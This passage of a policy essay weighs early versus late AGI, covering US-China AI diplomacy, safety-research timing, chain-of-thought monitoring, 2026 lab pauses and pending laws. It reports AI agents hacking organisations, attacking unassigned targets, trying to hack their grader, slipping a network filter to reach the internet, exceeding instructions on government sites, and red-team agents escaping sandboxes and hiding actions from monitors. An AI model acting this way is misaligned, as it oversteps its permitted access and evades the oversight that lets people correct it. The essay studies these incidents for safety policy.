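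The American government mostly rejects slowing down. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that Trump responded to the call with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" After meeting Xi Jinping later in September, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent agreed that staying ahead of China was important, but thought that AI companies should be accountable for what they make.

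Some members of Congress disagree. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants to pause advanced AI development urgently and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

In China, the commentators whom Qi interviewed for the state-run Global Times saw little difference between Amodei and Johnson, and thought both wanted to contain China and keep the United States dominant. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, thought that American companies had become nervous about how quickly Chinese models were improving. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them a decisive lead. China's foreign ministry replied more mildly that fear-mongering and confrontation would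 only hinder good governance.

The commentators are partly right, because holding China back is part of Amodei's plan. But he has given safety reasons for slowing down that would apply even if China did not exist. Ma's prediction that no company would slow down was also too sweeping, since several American developers paused some of their work in 2026.

Chip controls make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they also make it easier for Beijing to see any proposal to slow down as a trick. That suspicion matters even if it is partly wrong. A government that wants both an agreement and a larger lead may find that pursuing either one makes the other harder to get.

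Opinions differ on whether a large American lead helps negotiations. According to Noahpinion, China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. But such a lead also gives the United States less reason to cooperate. In September, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

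### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments now talk about AI. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little followed until May 2026, when Xi and Trump agreed to start an official dialogue, according to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. A few days later, at their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and another round of dialogue in November.

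The two governments don't quite agree on which meeting was their first AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry counts the September talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), while the American government described the November meeting as the first. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed the November meeting for the 27th. Three days before that date, Abiri (2026), writing in Caixin, still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

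In describing the agenda, Bessent has mentioned AI agents that nobody can control, and the danger that terrorists or criminals could use AI to get cyber or biological weapons. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also says he expects the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Abiri thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system. None of this would limit how fast either country develops AI, but agreeing on the dangers and how to test for them would make such a limit easier to negotiate later.

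Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action on its own. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check that the other side is complying.

#### Who will be in office

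If OpenAI's target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is realistic, Trump and Xi will probably both be in power when that happens. Trump has two years left in office, and most observers expect Xi to win a fourth term in 2027. If AGI arrived in the 2030s instead, the United States would have a different president, and by 2045 China would almost certainly have a different leader too.

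Trump's presidency both helps and hurts the prospects of an agreement. He opposes international regulation of AI, but he gets on well with Xi, and Beijing sees him as a restraint on American officials who want a harder line. He told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would have no trouble while both men were in power. A later president might be more willing to regulate AI companies but trust China less. Chip policy could also change. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggests that the United States might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

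He has also had less freedom to act since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. China threatened countermeasures in response to the new chip rules but then extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium and other critical minerals, so the trade truce survived. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* suggests that Xi wants calm relations with the United States before the 2027 party congress. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

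### When the rivalry favours early AGI

This argument for early AGI assumes that it would be safer for the United States to build it first. Many Chinese readers would assume the opposite and so want AGI later. Someone who fears only AI takeover would care whether the leading country, whichever it is, has enough time to be careful.

As of late 2026, the American lead seems likely to grow over the next year, as the chip rules and the defences against distillation take effect. Evidence about the lead in the 2030s is much weaker. The two governments do not seem close to an agreement to limit the pace of AI, but they have at least begun to discuss the dangers.

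For someone who would prefer an American lead, the possibilities are:

| American lead | Agreement with China | Which is safer | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts | Possible | Late | Waiting costs little, and both countries can slow down |
| Lasts | Not possible | Late, up to a point | The United States can slow down alone, but only by as much as its lead allows |
| Erodes | Possible | Late, if the agreement holds | If it collapses after the lead has gone, early AGI would have been safer |
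| Erodes | Not possible | Early, if a Chinese lead adds enough risk | The danger from a Chinese lead has to outweigh the safety work lost by hurrying |

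## What extra time has bought for safety

Hurrying means some safety work doesn't get done, whichever country is ahead, so it matters what that work would have achieved. In his timing model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists. Experiments with recent AI models and several pauses in 2026 provide some evidence on whether that is right.

### Whether safety research can wait for better models

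Defenders of OpenAI's 2023 position argued that a month of safety research achieves more once very capable systems exist, partly because each generation of models can help align the next. Using models this way assumes that building a good AI research assistant is much easier than solving alignment, and that checking the assistant's work is easier than doing it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why he now wants to slow down but would not have paused in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong. He believes the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave researchers another year or two before AI reaches critical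 levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

*Are short timelines actually bad?* took a different view of the 2023 models at the time, arguing that models at the level of GPT-3 had already made it possible to study deception by experiment. Researchers were also learning how neural networks work inside by studying models small enough to run on a laptop, some with only two layers. Amodei's comparison therefore seems too strong. Researchers in 2023 could not have watched a swarm of AI agents cooperate in a cyberattack, but they could already develop methods for looking inside a model.

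The same essay objects that research is mostly serial, because results build on earlier results. The work people can do in advance also tends to take the longest. If a method needs four successive six-month rounds of experiments, researchers who start two years before AGI finish just in time, while those who start one year before complete only two rounds, however many colleagues join them.

People take time to train, too. The essay cites an estimate that the number of technical AI safety researchers was growing by 28% a year. At that rate the field doubles in a little under three years and grows almost twelvefold in ten. It might not grow so fast during a long wait in which AI stayed unimpressive, because the release of GPT-3 probably made funders readier to pay for safety jobs. University groups had also found that interesting technical problems drew in more students than appeals to do good.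 (The essay doubted that progress after GPT-3 had added much to the growth in jobs.)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a month of research is worth one unit before very capable AI exists and four units afterwards. Twenty-four early months and six late ones are then worth 48 units, the same as twelve late months alone. If the early work also makes the late work 50% more productive, the first total rises to 60. Giving up the 24 early months for six more late ones would then reduce the total, even though a late month is worth at least four times as much as an early one.

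The high value of late months is also a reason to slow down late, but it doesn't by itself justify hurrying early. Hurrying early helps only if it makes the dangerous period last longer, and people who favor hurrying still need the overhang argument to show that it would.

### AI systems that do safety research

Late months would be worth even more if AI could do much of the research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which AI systems working as researchers mitigated all ten alignment failures they targeted. Anthropic compared their work with that of 28 human researchers.

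This is encouraging for anyone who plans to rely on AI labour during takeoff. It also weakens the objection about trained people, since a company can run more copies of a model far sooner than it can train more scientists. But before anyone can mitigate a failure, somebody has to notice it, and the worst failures may be those that no test reveals. Somebody must also judge whether a fix has removed the problem or only its symptoms, which is hard to do quickly. Success on ten chosen targets is little evidence that AI can do either task.

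The same systems also speed up work on capability. Amodei says that using AI to build its successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and he gives this as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Whether late months favour safety therefore depends on who can use the new models and what they use them for.

For the first 14 days after training a model, Anthropic will use it for safety, alignment and security work but not for research that expands capabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei wants a law to make the wait about 60 to 90 days at first for models that are significantly more powerful than their predecessors. If a company trained such a model every six months, 14 days would be about 8% of the cycle, while 60 to 90 days would be a third to a half. The longer wait would seriously change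 how companies work, but the 14-day wait is closer to a trial.

### Better models that are harder to monitor

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read it for signs of deceit or rule-breaking. This has been one of the most useful safety tools of recent years, but it works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is really doing.

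OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, has since said that such monitoring may become less effective as advanced models do more computation without showing it. Better models can therefore be harder to study, so safety research does not necessarily get easier with time.

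Even a modest loss in monitoring matters. If monitors catch 95% of a model's attempts to break its rules before an upgrade and 80% after it, four times as many attempts get past them. The new model would have to misbehave a quarter as often to be as safe as the old one.

OpenAI has begun to add other kinds of monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company estimates that this adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. An agent could therefore keep acting for up to an hour after the first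 sign of trouble, and a fast agent could do a lot in that time.

Classifiers like these rely more on research into models' internals than on reading their written reasoning. People could start that research early on small models, and this slow early work looks more valuable as reading written reasoning, the easier method, becomes less useful.

In a joint essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and that the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories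 calculate perplexity differently, which makes companies' figures hard to compare.

### Whether language models are unusually easy to align

Another argument for early AGI, suggested by Forethought, is that current methods might be unusually safe because language models learn about human values from human writing. A few years before language models became the dominant approach, many researchers expected AGI to come from agents trained from scratch on games. Early language models also had the advantage of not pursuing goals of their own.

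That last advantage has shrunk. Companies now train their models heavily with reinforcement learning, which has a model try tasks and rewards what succeeds. They also deploy the models as agents that work for hours towards a goal. Training still starts from human writing, but its later stages now look more like the game-playing approach that people used to worry about.

The incidents of 2026 can be read in two ways. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had told them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Amodei describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. An understanding of human values didn't prevent any of this. But the agents seem to have been overzealous about their tasks rather than hostile to people, and overzealousness may be easier to correct.

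Even if current methods are safer, hurrying is a roundabout way to benefit from that, because companies can choose which new methods to adopt. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses how safe and how easy to monitor a significant algorithmic advance is before using it in training. If such checks work, they preserve the safety advantage without giving up any time. Companies will probably face pressure to weaken them when a less transparent method turns out to be much more powerful, since a rival may adopt a method that one company refuses. The argument from easy alignment therefore has some force, mainly for people who think nobody will be able to resist a dangerous method once it exists.

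### The incidents behind the slowdowns

Time with capable systems also provides warnings. In 2023, a commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?* predicted that a slower takeoff would bring "warning shots", accidents serious enough to show everyone the danger, and that these would improve governance and reduce the pressure to rush.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents in 2026 in which AI models hacked organisations. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. After reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic said on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse hacked another company because of a mistake in the setup of a security test. In September Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies in a test the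 previous May, in one case by guessing passwords.

Warning shots can provide useful time only if somebody is looking for them, and the companies did not always recognise or disclose them promptly. Google disclosed its case about four months late, and only after a newspaper asked. Anthropic found its own by searching old records.

They did change some minds. The Hugging Face attack is Amodei's other reason for slowing down. He worries that a swarm with the same faults but more ability could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work twice:

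| Slowdown | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Lower-risk training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days at most | Work on less capable models |
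| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

(Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.)

### What OpenAI's pauses achieved

OpenAI's summer pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of cyber ability the company classes as critical. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen the closed environments in which it trains and tests models, attack them itself to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It moved safety research into the more secure environments first, and a significant amount of other work was still waiting to move when the company reported this in mid-August. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

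The improvements weren't enough to keep an agent in a training run off the live internet on 20 September. Its task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent wrote code to query other search engines. That failed, but it then found a gap in the network filter that let it question a public chatbot. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the internet.

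OpenAI stopped that run and later paused the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. Apparently it did not want to rely on the penalty.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to pause a few hours after a separate disclosure that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Some agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. According to OpenAI's own incident report, the training run triggered the pause.

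Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause that the company counts as 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company seems to count from the incident. If the wider pause began on 25 September, the date Condon gives, it lasted only about six days.

In that short time, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from closed environments, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI then fixed these weaknesses. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that the agents also discovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression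 tool that much of the web depends on.

This is probably the clearest case so far of extra time late in AI development being worth more than extra time early on. Nobody could have done this work in 2023, because no model then was good enough to find the weaknesses. But that same ability made the work necessary, because a weaker model would not have needed such strong safeguards.

Outside confirmation is limited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had separately found several vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

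Nearly all of this is containment, which limits what a misbehaving model can do but doesn't make it less inclined to misbehave. OpenAI did respond to a model's inclination to misbehave on 28 September, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's unauthorised behaviour. Containment is still useful because researchers need somewhere safe to study misaligned models. But Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two rest mainly on alignment, and a pause of days is too short for much alignment work.

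### Anthropic's six weeks

During the summer, Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments after finding the three break-ins. Its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described both steps. They did not reassure Amodei for long, and less than two weeks after the post he called on the whole industry to slow down.

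According to NDTV Profit, he wants companies to use the time to repair weaknesses in their day-to-day operations, such as monitoring and data management, and to do more alignment research. He also wants them to improve the still-limited methods of interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, and to develop better tests, because powerful models may be able to evade the current ones. He would link the pace to evidence, so that a model that reached a given level of capability could not advance or be released until its developer had shown that it was safe in specified ways.

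On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company, Anthropic, would start pre-training its next frontier model in January instead of November. No incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Amodei will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, which has meant what he calls "costly delays" (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

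The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Many of the first group came from teams that make models more capable, so the transfers also slow capability work. This partly answers the worry about trained people, since a large company can redeploy experienced engineers within weeks. Redeployment probably works better for security than for alignment research, where newcomers have more to learn.

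Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and has built restricted computing clusters where models are harder to steal. Claude is helping to write replacements for software from outside suppliers. The number of fixes is evidence of effort, but it doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be, which nobody will know until Anthropic has trained it.

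Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is small compared with the speed-up at Anthropic. If METR is right that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as a year ago, the remaining 46 weeks of a year still bring as much progress as about 92 weeks at the old pace. The actual loss is less than six weeks of progress, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

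Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the steps but thinks the argument for them is incomplete. Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he doesn't explain why he believes this or how the company would find out that it was wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Zvi thinks they have not fully delivered it, partly to protect trade secrets.

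Amodei admits a tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company hopes that others will copy its safety practices, which is more likely if it is a leader, but leading also accelerates the field. He thinks the record justifies the choice. Zvi objects that rivals copy the race to superintelligence as well as the safety practices, and that even the best practices remain far from adequate.

### Whether Altman has changed his mind

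Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement in favor of short timelines. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and added that this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

Altman went further on 30 November in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full. He called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and said these limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. He admitted that this is not a natural position for him. The essay accompanying the post says OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

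Neither statement, as the press quoted it, withdraws the earlier argument. The November post doesn't mention overhangs or whether AGI should have come later. Altman has also said it would be very bad if companies treated the next four years like the last four, but that is a judgment about the future and leaves open whether hurrying was right at the time.

His two views are consistent, because the 2023 plan was to start early and then go slowly. But the plan's value depends on going slowly. OpenAI did start early, but so far it has paused most of its frontier training for less than a month in total. It says that even the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to pause again.

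### Whether the laws will be ready

Governments also need time. European Union regulators have been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026. New York's law on frontier developers takes effect in January 2027, and audits under an Illinois law begin in 2028. How useful these measures are depends on when AI can do its own research. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028, while Forethought's middle scenario has AI research fully automated by the end of 2035. The table also shows what would have happened if OpenAI's milestone had come two years sooner.

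| Law | March 2026 | March 2028 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 5 months too late | 19 months early | 9 years early |
| New York | 10 months too late | 14 months early | 9 years early |
| Illinois audits | 22 to 33 months too late | Between 2 months early and 9 months late | 7 to 8 years early |

If AI development had been two years faster, the automated researcher would have arrived before all these laws. Better AI models do little to reduce this drawback of hurrying, because legislatures pass laws in stages, one after another. The European Parliament approved its version of the EU law in June 2023, and enforcement began more than three years later.

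Defenders of short timelines reply that regulators respond to technology they can see, so the years before AI is impressive may produce few laws. The calls for new rules after the summer's incidents give this some support. But passing those rules takes time, and if takeoff is fast there may not be enough.

Amodei's second essay proposes a federal law that would go much further than requiring developers to publish safety plans. Developers would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block those that were too dangerous. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also limit how far AI could improve itself without human involvement, and stop models from passing certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers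 these thresholds to limits on computing power because he thinks companies could get around such limits more easily.

No such law exists, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in slowing AI down. Zvi doubts that the reporting rules would constrain a company that complied only on paper. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

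A federal law could also weaken existing state protections if it overrode them. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise how the bill treated state laws. Amodei now says that federal rules should be a minimum and states should be free to go further in most areas.
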